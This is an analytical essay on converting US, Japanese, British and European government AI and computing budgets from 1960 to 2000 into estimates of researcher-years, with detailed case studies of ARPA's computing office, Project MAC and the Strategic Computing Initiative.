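# Government AI programme budgets, 1960 to 2000, as evidence of research effort

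## From a budget to a count of researcher-years

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. Most histories date the field from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Between 1960 and 2000 governments paid for much of the work. In the United States most of the public money came from one defence agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, at times called DARPA). Japan, Britain, the European Community and the Soviet Union ran large computing programmes that included AI. Many records of these budgets survive, but far fewer of how many people did the research. Budgets are therefore the easier starting point for estimating how much effort has gone into AI since 1956, by working back from the money to the number of people.

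Forecasters are the people who most want a count of researcher-years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly updates on the inputs to AI research, plus the news that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. That person's forecast should depend partly on how one measures the effort that has failed so far. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 4% when he measured effort in calendar years and about 8% when he used researcher-years. Jonah Sinick and a co-author, in an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, likewise argue that funding, researcher-years adjusted for quality and computing power are more relevant to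 a forecast than calendar years.

No census of AI researchers exists for these decades. Davidson found no source that reported how fast their number grew, and so used proxies such as conference attendance and counts of papers, which gave growth rates from 3% to 21% a year. Over forty years, a field would roughly triple at the lowest rate and grow about two-thousandfold at the highest. Sinick and the co-author compared AI with computer science by journals, publications, conferences, prizes and organisations. AI was around a tenth of computer science on most of these measures but 63% on one, and they judged the data too thin for a robust conclusion. niplav (2025) instead used a model that assumes different growth rates for the early years, the "AI winters" (periods when funding and interest fell sharply) and the modern era, then adds up the research-years. One caveat to that model is that the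 definition of an AI researcher has changed over the period.

Next to all this a budget looks rather solid. It has a date and a currency, and somebody had to sign for it.

### What a researcher-year is

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year, or two people doing it half time. Statisticians use nearly the same unit, called the "full-time equivalent" (FTE). *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), defines it as the hours spent on research and development (R&D) over a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A professor who teaches for 60% of a working year and does research for the rest contributes 0.4 of a researcher-year.

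Research money also pays for people who are not researchers. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for R&D statistics, counts technicians and clerical staff who serve a project directly as R&D personnel, but not as researchers. It excludes cleaners, canteen workers, security guards and central computer department staff from the personnel count but includes their cost in R&D expenditure. Dividing a budget by a salary will therefore overstate the number of researchers.

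An early case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows why researcher-years are hard to count. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky set up MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in 1957 through a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch [machine]", and in return agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's six mathematics graduate students. The secretary and the keypunch cost money but add no researcher-years. The two professors were presumably also teaching. The students count only for the part of the year they spent on AI, which nobody seems to have recorded. Because the agreement was spoken, there is also no budget line with "AI" in it.

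### Announced, appropriated, obligated, spent

A single programme can have several totals, depending on the stage at which someone reads the books.

The *announced total*, or headline figure, is a programme's publicly known figure, such as $1 billion or £350 million, and is a statement of intent. An *appropriation* is money that a legislature grants. In the United States, according to the budget glossary of the GAO (the audit office of Congress), an appropriation act gives agencies legal authority to make commitments and payments. An *obligation* is such a commitment, made when an agency signs a contract or awards a grant. An *expenditure* is money paid out.

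US law forbids agencies to commit more than they have available from appropriations, so over the whole life of a programme, obligations should total no more than appropriations, and expenditure no more than obligations. Within a single year, they can come in any order of size. Suppose an agency signs a three-year research contract for $9 million at the end of 1985 and commits the full sum at once. It records $9 million of obligations for 1985 and none for the next three years, but it pays out about $3 million a year from 1986 to 1988, while the researchers are at work. Of the four figures, expenditure follows the work most closely, so it is the one to use in the conversion.

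The surviving figure is often not the amount a programme spent. The OECD notes that government budget data for R&D "record appropriations rather than expenditures", and that the amount of research performed may differ from what the government expected when it set the money aside.

### The conversion

The formula itself is short:

**researcher-years = (money spent × AI share ÷ full cost per researcher-year) − double counting**

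The *AI share* is the fraction of a computing budget that paid for work on AI, under a stated definition of AI. The *full cost per researcher-year* is the cost of one researcher's salary, overheads, support staff, equipment and travel for one year. *Double counting* is counting the same person's work twice because two budgets report it. In the formula, the term stands for the number of researcher-years to subtract.

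Every term can go wrong:

- **Money spent** comes out too high when the only figure to hand is an announcement or an appropriation and part of the money never went out.
- **The AI share** moves with the definition, and few agencies kept their accounts by any definition of AI at all.
- **Full cost** differs between countries, decades and kinds of laboratory, so a 1985 price applied to a 1965 budget will give too few people.
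- **Double counting** is hard to remove without names or project lists, because two funders can each report the whole of a project that they shared.

Sinick and a co-author estimated the AI share of a more recent budget, the $636 million that the US National Science Foundation had for computer science in 2011. Of this, $169 million went to a division called Information and Intelligent Systems, which ran three programmes, one of them close to AI. They had no figures for each programme, so they assumed that each got a third, which makes $56 million, or 9% of the total. The equal split is a sensible guess, but the estimate depends on it, and estimates from the older budgets depend on similar assumptions.

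Economists have used a similar formula for years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides US investment in research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with four or more years of college. The result, which the paper calls the "effective" number of researchers, rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s. Because the paper divides by earnings rather than full cost, its result can be used to measure growth but not headcount. If salary is half of full cost in every year, the method gives twice the true number of researchers but the correct growth rate.

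Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) are wary even of the growth rate in their survey of methods in this area, *Estimating Idea Production*, because where spending is already large, more money partly raises the price of research. Dividing by wages corrects for some of that, but the next researcher a field hires may be less productive than its current average.

In an invented example, a government spends $10 million on a computing programme, 40% of the money goes to AI, and a researcher-year costs $100,000. That is $4 million of AI research, or 40 researcher-years. The table changes one input at a time.

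| Change to the example | Calculation | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million × 40% ÷ $100,000 | 40 |
| The agency pays out only $7 million | $7 million × 40% ÷ $100,000 | 28 |
| A narrow definition puts the AI share at 20% | $10 million × 20% ÷ $100,000 | 20 |
| A broad definition puts it at 60% | $10 million × 60% ÷ $100,000 | 60 |
| A researcher-year costs $80,000 | $10 million × 40% ÷ $80,000 | 50 |
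| A researcher-year costs $150,000 | $10 million × 40% ÷ $150,000 | 27 |
| Another budget already reports 10 of the 40 | 40 − 10 | 30 |

Each of these changes looks plausible, and none alone changes the answer by more than a factor of two. But their effects multiply, so together they can change it much more. With $7 million, a 20% share and a cost of $150,000 per researcher-year, the programme bought about 9 researcher-years. With $10 million, a 60% share and a cost of $80,000, it bought 75, about eight times as many.

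Combining them that way is pessimistic because it assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. If the three errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms narrows the gap between low and high from a factor of eight to a little under four. About 70% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) then comes from the AI share. The ranges are made up, so that percentage is not evidence in itself. But changing the definition of AI can easily change the share threefold, and only an unusual payroll would change the cost of a researcher that much.

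### The six programmes

The headline figures below are the ones in common circulation.

| Programme | Country | Years | Headline figure | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office | United States | from 1962 | No single total | Computing for military command and control |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military systems |
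| Fifth Generation Computer Systems project | Japan | 1982–1992 | About $850 million, as reported at the launch | Computers designed for logical inference |
| Alvey programme | United Kingdom | 1983–1988 | £350 million | A stronger British computing industry, through joint research by firms and universities |
| ESPRIT | European Community | 1984–1998 | 1.5 billion ECU (the unit of account before the euro) for the first phase | A competitive European computing industry |
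| Cybernetics institutes | Soviet Union | 1960s–1980s | None | Automated control and economic planning |

A total of the fourth column would be misleading, because the figures are in different currencies and mix planned spending with actual payments, and public money with money that firms were supposed to contribute. The stated aims also don't show how much of each programme was AI.

### Best record, or political record

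People who have worked with these budgets tend to take one of two attitudes to them.

One reason to use budgets is that they are the best consistent record available. Agencies had to account for their money every year in the same unit, while nobody had to count AI researchers. The National Research Council traces US federal funding for computer science research from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995. Its figures for industry are less complete, and those for seven of the years between 1977 and 1996 are estimates based on ratios from other years. The council also finds that DARPA provided the bulk of US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, so one agency's accounts cover a good part of the field. Government budgets still miss some work, such as the Dartmouth workshop, which the Rockefeller Foundation funded with $7,500 while companies paid their own researchers.

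The other view is that budgets reflect politics more than work. The people who choose a programme's title and headline figure are trying to persuade a legislature or impress a rival country. The National Research Council observes that controversy over AI affected both its funding and the objectives of many research programmes. J.C.R. Licklider, who first ran ARPA's computing office, treated AI as part of a general charter for "Computers, Command, and Control", and the work he and his successors supported under AI included graphics as well as theorem proving. McCarthy and Minsky, who received this funding, could regard their research in the first ten to fifteen years as essentially free of immediate applications. A military heading is therefore poor evidence of what researchers did day to day, and so is the absence of an AI heading, since some engineers who built systems that behaved intelligently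 did not consider themselves AI researchers.

The sceptics seem right about labels, which mainly affect the AI share. Their case against expenditure figures is weaker, because politics can inflate an announcement more easily than a payroll. They also lack a cleaner substitute, since publication counts depend on labels too. In the database that Sinick and a co-author used, AI made up about 10% of computer science papers, or about 20% with neighbouring subjects such as computer vision included.

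Errors in what gets labelled as AI make the total wrong, and they also distort the growth rate if the proportional error changes over time. Such changes are to be expected in a field that went in and out of fashion. Even with a fixed definition, measured growth can depend on how broad that definition is. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow measure of its inputs can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. AI was very new in 1960, so someone counting only self-described AI projects and someone counting everything that fed into them could report quite different growth from the same budgets.

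## Finding the AI share of a computing budget: ARPA from 1962 to 1982

ARPA supported AI research for about six years before it gave AI a budget line. Estimating its AI spending in those years requires examining its contracts with particular laboratories and relying a good deal on the recollections of people who worked there. ARPA had an AI line from 1969, but the budget headings and the work funded under that line changed over the next decade.

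### Before ARPA

Funding for AI was tiny at first. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, mainly to cover the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The US government was already investing $15 million to $20 million a year in computing by 1950, according to the National Research Council. AI did not yet have a name then, and hardly anyone was researching it.

The first government money for AI went to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. With the programmer J.C. Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid nearly all the cost through RAND, the think tank it had set up after the Second World War, and had also paid for the computer. Simon's students then continued the work at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie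 Mellon University), mostly with Air Force and Navy money. The National Research Council describes their work as part of the school's wider study of how people make decisions. A search of 1950s accounts for "artificial intelligence" would therefore miss it. The search would also miss the health agencies, which Newell discusses in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Allen Newell Interview* (1991) as early funders of university computing.

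Joel Moses, who joined MIT's AI group as a graduate student, recalled that Minsky and McCarthy asked their laboratory's director for $50,000 in about 1958 and got it. He was speaking more than forty years later to four MIT students, whose history of the group, *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), draws on interviews and archives. If the figure is right, ARPA's money raised the group's income about fifteenfold in 1963.

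### What the computing office had to spend

ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) opened in 1962 and chose its computing programmes to remove bottlenecks in command and control, according to *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation* (Norberg, 1997). *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense*, a 1973 draft report, dates the start of support for AI to 1963.

Even the office's first budget is uncertain. An online history of computer graphics, *J.C.R.Licklider*, puts it at $14 million, but that is not a strong source. The office also did not yet have its later boundaries. SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in a database of archival records, dates the separation of computing from behavioural science to 1964.

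For the years after that, computer science spending has to be estimated roughly from ARPA's total budget, which reached nearly $300 million in the mid-1960s and fell to a little over $200 million in the early 1970s. Historically, about a tenth of the agency's money went to computer science, which suggests $20 million to $30 million a year. The next firm figure is for 1982. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reports that IPTO's budget stagnated in the mid-1970s, hit a low in 1979 and reached $82 million by 1982.

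None of these totals separates out AI. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* lists six fields in which the office made fundamental advances: time-sharing, graphics, networking, microprocessor design, parallel processing and AI. An equal split among them, like the one Sinick and a co-author used for the National Science Foundation, would give AI 17%. A better estimate is possible for one large contract.

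### Project MAC

In 1963 MIT used ARPA money to start Project MAC, which brought the institute's computer researchers together. Its largest task was time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once from their own terminals. MAC stood for both "Multiple-Access Computer" and "Machine-Aided Cognition", the second of which referred to AI.

The National Research Council gives the project's budget as $2.3 million a year, with roughly a third for AI. Chiou and colleagues report $2.2 million for the first contract and add that the project guaranteed Minsky's AI Group a third of each year's award. AI therefore received about $0.77 million a year, or $0.73 million on the smaller total. This is very good evidence by the standards of the 1960s, because the people involved agreed on the share at the time, so nobody had to reconstruct it later.

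It is less clear what the third paid for. Some members of the AI Group were graduate students who worked on vision, language and the representation of knowledge. Others were programmers, many of them undergraduates, who built the machines and software that the students used. By 1967 the group's leaders could see that Project MAC's main time-sharing system would be late, so the programmers wrote their own. They also helped choose a computer memory that eventually cost $400,000, more than half of the group's annual allowance.

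These two costs affect the conversion to researcher-years differently. The memory is equipment, which belongs in the full cost of a researcher-year, so including it doesn't distort the conversion as long as that cost comes from a laboratory with similar machines. The programmers are harder to classify, because they were on an AI payroll but writing an operating system is not studying intelligence. Jerome Saltzer, who worked on time-sharing elsewhere in Project MAC, told Chiou and colleagues that in the AI Group "the system would support the research, the system wasn't the research".

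There is also a case for counting more than the third, because some of the money for time-sharing was a cost of doing AI. McCarthy had proposed time-sharing in 1959 largely because he needed it for AI. Under the older method, batch processing, programmers handed in punched cards and waited hours for the result, which Saltzer said "was death on AI programming". Many of the AI students later used Project MAC's shared computer regularly.

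The table shows how much the estimated AI share varies. The graphics row and the row for half of the remaining money use invented proportions, because neither has a recorded figure.

| What counts as AI | Amount a year | Share of Project MAC |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Group's third, less the price of the memory | $0.37 million | 16% |
| The AI Group's third | $0.77 million | 33% |
| The third plus graphics, if graphics took a tenth of the budget | $1.0 million | 43% |
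| The third plus half of the remaining money, as a tool for AI | $1.53 million | 67% |
| Everything | $2.3 million | 100% |

Counting work on Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy devised for AI in 1958, would add little to the AI share. The AI Group developed Lisp, so the third already includes most of MIT's work on it. An analyst who regards Lisp as a general contribution to programming would have to subtract money. Lisp matters more in the 1970s, when ARPA promoted computers built to run it, and an analyst has to decide whether designing them is AI research or computer engineering.

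The plain third seems the best measure of research effort. Time-sharing also served physicists and engineers, and it should not count as AI research just because an AI researcher wanted it first. But a third may be too high for the late 1960s. Saltzer remembered that by then Multics, the project's second time-sharing system, was "soaking up all of the money", and that the AI people had trouble getting theirs.

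Project MAC also shows how double counting can start. ARPA awarded the first contract through the Office of Naval Research, which handled the paperwork. Anyone who adds the Navy's spending on AI to ARPA's has to check that no contract is counted in both totals.

### Licklider's idea of AI

Applying MIT's one-third figure to all of IPTO would require a definition of AI that everyone in the office shared, but its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, separated AI from other computing differently than later researchers did. Licklider was a psychologist whose great hope was a close partnership between people and computers. In a 1960 paper, he predicted that the two together would think as no human brain had ever thought. From that point of view, a better display screen and a better theorem-prover serve the same goal.

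According to the historians Norberg and O'Neill, whom the National Research Council quotes, IPTO's AI work under Licklider and his immediate successors included graphics, theorem proving, problem solving, language, pattern recognition, heuristic programming (the use of rules of thumb to search for solutions) and "intelligent automata". *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* uses a much narrower scheme. It lists four "core" problems, which are heuristics, representation, modelling and automatic programming, and treats language, perception and acting under uncertainty as "shell" problems, whose solutions depend on the core. Of IPTO's topics, theorem proving and problem solving fit easily in the core, language and pattern recognition fall in the shell, and graphics does not appear.

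The scheme is a useful warning against counting only the core, which would leave out most of the work on speech and vision, among the most expensive things ARPA paid for. It dates from only about ten years after Licklider's first grants. The draft explicitly does not rank the shell as less important, and it would be a mistake to use the scheme as a test of what counts as AI.

ARPA's own files may not show what researchers did with the money either. In an interview that Roland quotes, Newell said that in the 1960s Carnegie described its plans to ARPA only in general terms. Once the grant arrived, he said, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

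### The AI line appears

Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO in 1969 and set up a formal AI programme, divided into subprogrammes. This gave AI a line in the budget and brought more reports and more questions from the Department of Defense and Congress. The National Research Council finds that AI funding to Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not fall much. There is also no sign that it rose sharply. A graph of the new budget line from its first year would make the field appear to start suddenly, although the change was mainly in the bookkeeping.

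MIT is a good example of existing work getting a new label. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969), then heads of Project MAC's AI Group, described the group's computer vision research in detail. In 1970 the group left Project MAC and became a separate laboratory. That December, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) planned more work on vision under their own ARPA-sponsored contract. Patrick Winston, then a student there, told Chiou and colleagues that the graduate students hardly noticed the split and that "nothing really changed". The accounts, however, now showed a separate AI contract and a smaller Project MAC.

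Stanford's AI budget heading covers some theory that may not be AI and leaves out some research that plainly is. In January 1973 Stanford University (1973) asked ARPA for $3 million over two years, with separate budgets for artificial intelligence, heuristic programming and network protocols. The AI budget was $1.25 million a year, or $2.5 million of the total. It included the mathematical theory of computation, which many people would class as computer science. It did not include heuristic programming, which covered DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules and became one of the best-known AI systems of the period. Heuristic programming had been part of Stanford's AI project until January 1970, when it got its own budget.

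Stanford also provides one of the few headcounts. Its AI project began in June 1963 with ARPA money for six people, and had 15 by January 1965. In June 1973 the laboratory had 128 members, about two-thirds of whom received at least some support from ARPA. Roughly 85 people therefore shared $1.25 million a year, or about $15,000 each. This is so low that many of them were probably students or had other sources of income, so they should not be counted as 85 researcher-years.

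### Speech understanding

The largest clearly new item of these years was the Speech Understanding Research programme. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a computer that could follow 10,000 words of English from any speaker. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room.

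The work went to five main groups, among them Carnegie, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The programme cost $15 million over its life, four times as much per year as AI at Project MAC. It was a real addition to research, with new teams and a defined goal.

The speech programme's place in the AI total is less certain. Speech is a shell problem in the 1973 scheme, and engineers and statisticians outside AI contributed to some of the methods. Carnegie's DRAGON program, for instance, used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of probabilities. Excluding the programme would remove $3 million a year from a budget in which Stanford's whole AI laboratory cost $1.25 million. Including it risks double counting, because Carnegie and SRI also had general AI money from ARPA, and the same researchers may have drawn on both.

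The programme ended in a dispute over whether it had met its goals. Roland writes that ARPA cut speech funding drastically after the research failed to reach its benchmarks. The National Research Council writes more cautiously that Carnegie's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them, but that nobody had settled the details of the tests beforehand, and that ARPA did not fund the second five years Roberts had planned. For a budget estimate, the $3 million a year stops in about 1976 on either account.

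### The Mansfield Amendment and relabelling

Researchers and officials sometimes relabel the same work because a funder's priorities have changed, which makes budget headings a less reliable guide to what was funded. Those involved with ARPA had a strong reason to do this.

In 1969, with opposition to the Vietnam War growing, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted research by the Department of Defense. The text quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* allowed research with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", so Roland's summary that the department should conduct no basic research is too strong. Congress repealed the provision the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted in response.

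Roberts later said that, for AI, the amendment meant that he and his staff had to produce more paperwork and defend programmes on a different basis. They wrote the submissions to Congress so that "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". By his own account, then, they relabelled the work. But the amendment also changed some of it. Roberts said that IPTO had to include more development work alongside the research, to get a mix that it could defend.

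One way to tell a change of label from a change in the work is to follow people and projects across it. If the same group is still working on the same problem under a new heading, probably only the label has changed. If a group loses its money, or starts building something for a particular user, the work has changed. MIT's vision research around 1970 looks like a change of label, while the events of 1975 look like a change in the work.

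### Heilmeier

George Heilmeier became director of ARPA that year. A panel prompted by the Lighthill report, a sceptical 1973 British survey of AI, had already raised doubts about the field. Heilmeier thought AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He read the contracting documents himself and insisted on milestones and concrete products.

According to Roland, about 60% of IPTO's whole budget went to basic research and 40% to applied research at the start of the 1970s. In the second half of the decade the proportions were roughly reversed, while the total stayed flat under Heilmeier. An analyst who looked only at basic research would therefore see funding fall by about a third, even though the total had not changed.

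Some of this may have been reclassification, but much of it was a real change in what ARPA funded. ARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular, and paid for a simulated Navy command centre. Heilmeier wanted computers that could read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech and help interpret sonar. Researchers who had been free to choose their own problems now had to show how the Department of Defense could use their results.

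By 1975 IPTO was using the name "Intelligent Systems" for a group of programmes that included AI, while speech and image understanding had their own headings. That spring Heilmeier ordered that the Intelligent Systems budget be held level for the coming year and that the same money also cover applications. A new programme on "intelligent terminals" joined the group with additional funds. The total budget under the heading could therefore grow while spending on basic AI research within it shrank.

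The AI budget line was misleading in both halves of the 1970s. Around 1970 the headings changed much more than the work did, except in speech, while after 1975 the work changed a great deal under fairly steady headings. The level budget of the late 1970s is a fair guide to research effort if applied work counts, but it overstates how many people worked on general problems of intelligence.

### A low and a high estimate

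The best single figure for ARPA's AI spending comes from Licklider, who returned to run IPTO in 1974. In spring 1975 he put the total for basic AI research at more than $50 million over somewhat more than ten years. He was answering critics who thought the money had bought little of military value, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the total.

Funding for individual laboratories provides a check on his figure. ARPA had four main AI centres: MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and SRI. If each received $0.77 million a year from 1963 to 1969, as MIT's group did, and $1.25 million a year from 1970 to 1974, as Stanford's did in 1973, the total is about $47 million. The assumption is crude, since Stanford started with six people and SRI's centre opened only in 1966, and the total omits smaller centres. Still, it is close to his figure.

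The low estimate below counts money that went to AI under that name. It uses Licklider's figure of $50 million for the years to 1974 and assigns $20 million of that to the 1960s, in line with the total for the four centres. It then assumes spending of $6 million a year until 1979, followed by steady growth towards the $22 million that DARPA gave basic AI research in 1984.

The high estimate uses a definition of AI closer to Licklider's and includes speech, images, graphics and some interactive computing. Up to 1979, it counts half of IPTO's budget as AI, assuming that budget averaged $20 million a year in the 1960s, $25 million in the early 1970s and $30 million in the late 1970s. For 1980 to 1982, it uses $29 million a year, roughly DARPA's 1984 spending on basic and applied AI outside the Strategic Computing Initiative.

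| Period | Low estimate (current dollars) | High estimate (current dollars) | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | $20 million | $70 million | MIT's third; Licklider's total |
| 1970–1974 | $30 million | $60 million | Stanford's AI budget; Licklider's total; the speech programme |
| 1975–1979 | $30 million | $75 million | One instruction to hold spending level |
| 1980–1982 | $30 million | $85 million | IPTO's 1982 budget; the 1984 figures |
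| **Total** | **$110 million** | **$290 million** | |

The low figures to 1974 are the firmest, although the division between the 1960s and the early 1970s is approximate. The high figures are guesswork throughout, because no source gives the share as half and IPTO's average budgets are estimates. The figures for 1975 to 1979 are the weakest in both columns, because no total is recorded for AI or for IPTO and the instruction to hold spending level covered only one of the five years. Both columns for 1980 and 1981 are worked back from later figures. IPTO's budget for 1982 was $82 million, but AI's share of it is unknown.

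## Announced money and spent money: the Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's AI spending is better documented after 1982, but one programme dominates the figures, and most of it was not AI. In 1983 the agency launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, wanted to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that progress in each would help the others. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted military applications to drive the research. The programme began with three: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Its budget had to cover the hardware and these applications as well as the AI software.

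The announced budget was $1 billion, and DARPA's accounts show almost exactly that amount. The budget is still not a safe basis for estimating research effort, as it normally would be with so close a match. DARPA had much less money in the first five years than it had planned, and in the two years with good records, only about a fifth of the money went to AI research.

### A total exact to the cent

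Roland, who wrote the programme's history with Philip Shiman, never found an accounting of its cost. In May 1998 Roland filed a freedom-of-information request to find out how much money the programme had received, from what sources, and how DARPA had spent it. Two months later the Department of Defense sent two undated lists, each labelled with an account code. One list covers 1983 to 1986 and comes to $41,817,979.00, and the other covers 1984 to 1993 and comes to $958,599,796.68. Together they total $1,000,417,775.68.

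The lists do not show which appropriations these sums came from, or whether they are obligations or expenditures. The difference between the two is probably small for the programme as a whole, because contractors would have drawn most of the money by 1998, but it matters more for single years.

People also told Roland, without providing documents, that secret money had passed in and out of the budget. Congress publishes the Department of Defense's total appropriation but not the secret programmes inside it, and the department "taxes" its agencies' open budgets to pay for them. Elias Kallis, a former head of programme management at IPTO, thought that about as much secret money flowed in as out. Even if he was right, the AI share could be wrong, because the money taken out might have come from AI while the money put in paid for something else.

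### Plan against outcome

The table compares the original plan with later figures. The years are US fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Planned in 1983 | Outcome | Other figures on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $50 million | No total in Roland's history | $49 million, implied by the federal AI tables below |
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million spent | $62.9 million |
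| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million usable | $142 million requested; $116 million allocated |
| 1987 | About $150 million | $102.3 million allocated | $92 million, implied by the federal AI tables |
| 1988 | About $150 million | $132 million allocated | $115 million |

DARPA's original plan of October 1983 did not set figures for 1987 and 1988 but put the five-year cost at about $600 million, which implies roughly $150 million for each of those years.

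Most of the shortfall in 1985 came from moving work to another budget. DARPA had planned to develop chips made of gallium arsenide, which withstands radiation better than silicon, but that work went to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which ran President Reagan's missile defence programme. DARPA's *Justification of Estimates for Fiscal Year 1986* (1985), a budget submission to Congress, records this transfer and also the move of research on processing signals with light from Strategic Computing to the agency's basic research account, where it added $5.6 million to the electronics budget for 1986. The researchers presumably continued their work under the new budgets, so although Strategic Computing lost 28% of its planned budget for the year, the research lost much less. Neither transfer involved AI.

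Even the total for 1985 is uncertain. DARPA later reported $62.9 million instead of $68.2 million. One of Roland's notes has $63.2 million, but that looks like a misprint, because the amounts the note lists for industry, universities and government laboratories add up to $68.2 million.

In 1986 the programme's budget shrank in several stages. DARPA asked for $142 million. A Senate committee recommended cutting $42 million, but a group of senators got the money restored, and in January DARPA still expected the full amount. By March it had $116 million. Congress had cut military research generally, and in December 1985 Reagan had signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts meant to balance the federal budget by 1990. Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so the rest of the Department of Defense had to absorb their share of the cuts. Congress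 also earmarked $12 million of the programme's money for a new computing centre at Syracuse University, which left $104 million. The Syracuse money may have paid some researchers, but not for work that DARPA had planned.

DARPA's own leaders held money back as well. James Tegnalia, the acting director in late 1985, was more interested in weapons than computers. In January 1986 IPTO was still waiting for $5.5 million of that year's Strategic Computing money.

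The $132 million for 1988 was the programme's highest allocation. But DARPA's annual report that November listed only $115 million, of which Congress had again earmarked $12 million. Roland suggests that Congress may have taken back money that DARPA had not committed in time.

DARPA had about $420 million to $470 million for the five years, depending on the figures used, against a planned $600 million. To reach $1 billion by 1993, it would have needed another $530 million to $580 million over the next five years, or at least $106 million a year. This is hard to reconcile with Roland's finding that the annual allocation had fallen below $100 million by 1990. By then, high-performance computing had also become a separate programme, and a large part of the money had moved with it.

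One possible explanation is that the $1 billion includes money from SDIO. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on computer architectures, made up for some of the cuts by helping SDIO with its troubled architectures programme. SDIO contributed $15.2 million in 1987 and $209.2 million in total by 1992. In one three-year contract with IBM, worth $7.8 million, DARPA paid $2 million and SDIO paid the rest. If the two lists include SDIO's contributions, DARPA's own spending was nearer $800 million. No record settles the question, and anyone adding up American computing budgets could easily count this money twice.

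### How much of it was AI

Strategic Computing had a separate budget for AI technology, which covered speech recognition, natural language, computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). This budget was $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987, or 19% and 22% of the programme's usable money.

These shares are higher than they would have been without the cuts, because AI lost less than other parts of the programme. Between January and the summer of 1986, DARPA cut the AI budget by 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and the architectures budget by 38%, from $40.2 million to $24.9 million. An estimate that assumes AI shrank in line with the whole programme would therefore give too low a figure for AI.

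The number of researchers working on architectures probably fell faster than the budget. Squires kept almost all the money for building prototype computers but cut spending on software, development tools and performance modelling from $20.8 million to $6.2 million. Software spending goes mostly on salaries, while prototypes need a lot of hardware.

The larger uncertainty is whether the military applications count as AI. Roland's history gives no annual total for them. DARPA originally planned to spend $150 million in 1986, including $27 million on applications. They received about $19 million if DARPA cut them in proportion to the whole programme, or the full $27 million if it spared them. Either figure is possible, because about $59 million remained after spending on AI technology and architectures. That money covered applications and everything else, including chips, networks and shared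 equipment such as Lisp machines.

| What counts as AI | 1986 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology only | $19.8 million (19%) | $22.9 million (22%) |
| AI technology and applications, if applications kept their planned 18% share | $38.5 million (37%) | $41.3 million (40%) |
| AI technology and applications, if applications received $27 million | $46.8 million (45%) | $49.9 million (49%) |

There are good reasons to include the applications, because they were themselves AI systems. The Navy's battle-management work produced an expert system called FRESH, which monitored the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped to assign them. By 1987 it could complete in ninety minutes tasks that usually took the staff fifteen hours. The office in charge of the driverless vehicle also paid the University of Maryland and the firm Hughes for research on vision and route-planning software, much like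 the work in the AI technology budget.

Much of the applications money paid for engineering. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the driverless vehicle under a contract whose first phase cost more than $13 million. The company had to give public demonstrations on a fixed schedule, and its engineers avoided new methods that might fail in front of an audience. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained in 1987 that the engineers spent much of their effort "shopping" for existing techniques to combine for a demonstration. The vehicle also got a new engine, chassis and shell that year.

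The AI technology budget is the better starting point for counting research effort, though it is somewhat too low. Adding all the applications gives a reasonable upper figure. Neither count includes the new parallel computers, which use many processors at once. DARPA first wanted several of them for AI, and an analyst could defend including them in 1984. But by 1987 Squires had realised that they were also well suited to numerical work, and scientific computing later became their main purpose. An analyst who counts them as AI therefore has to choose a date after which to exclude them.

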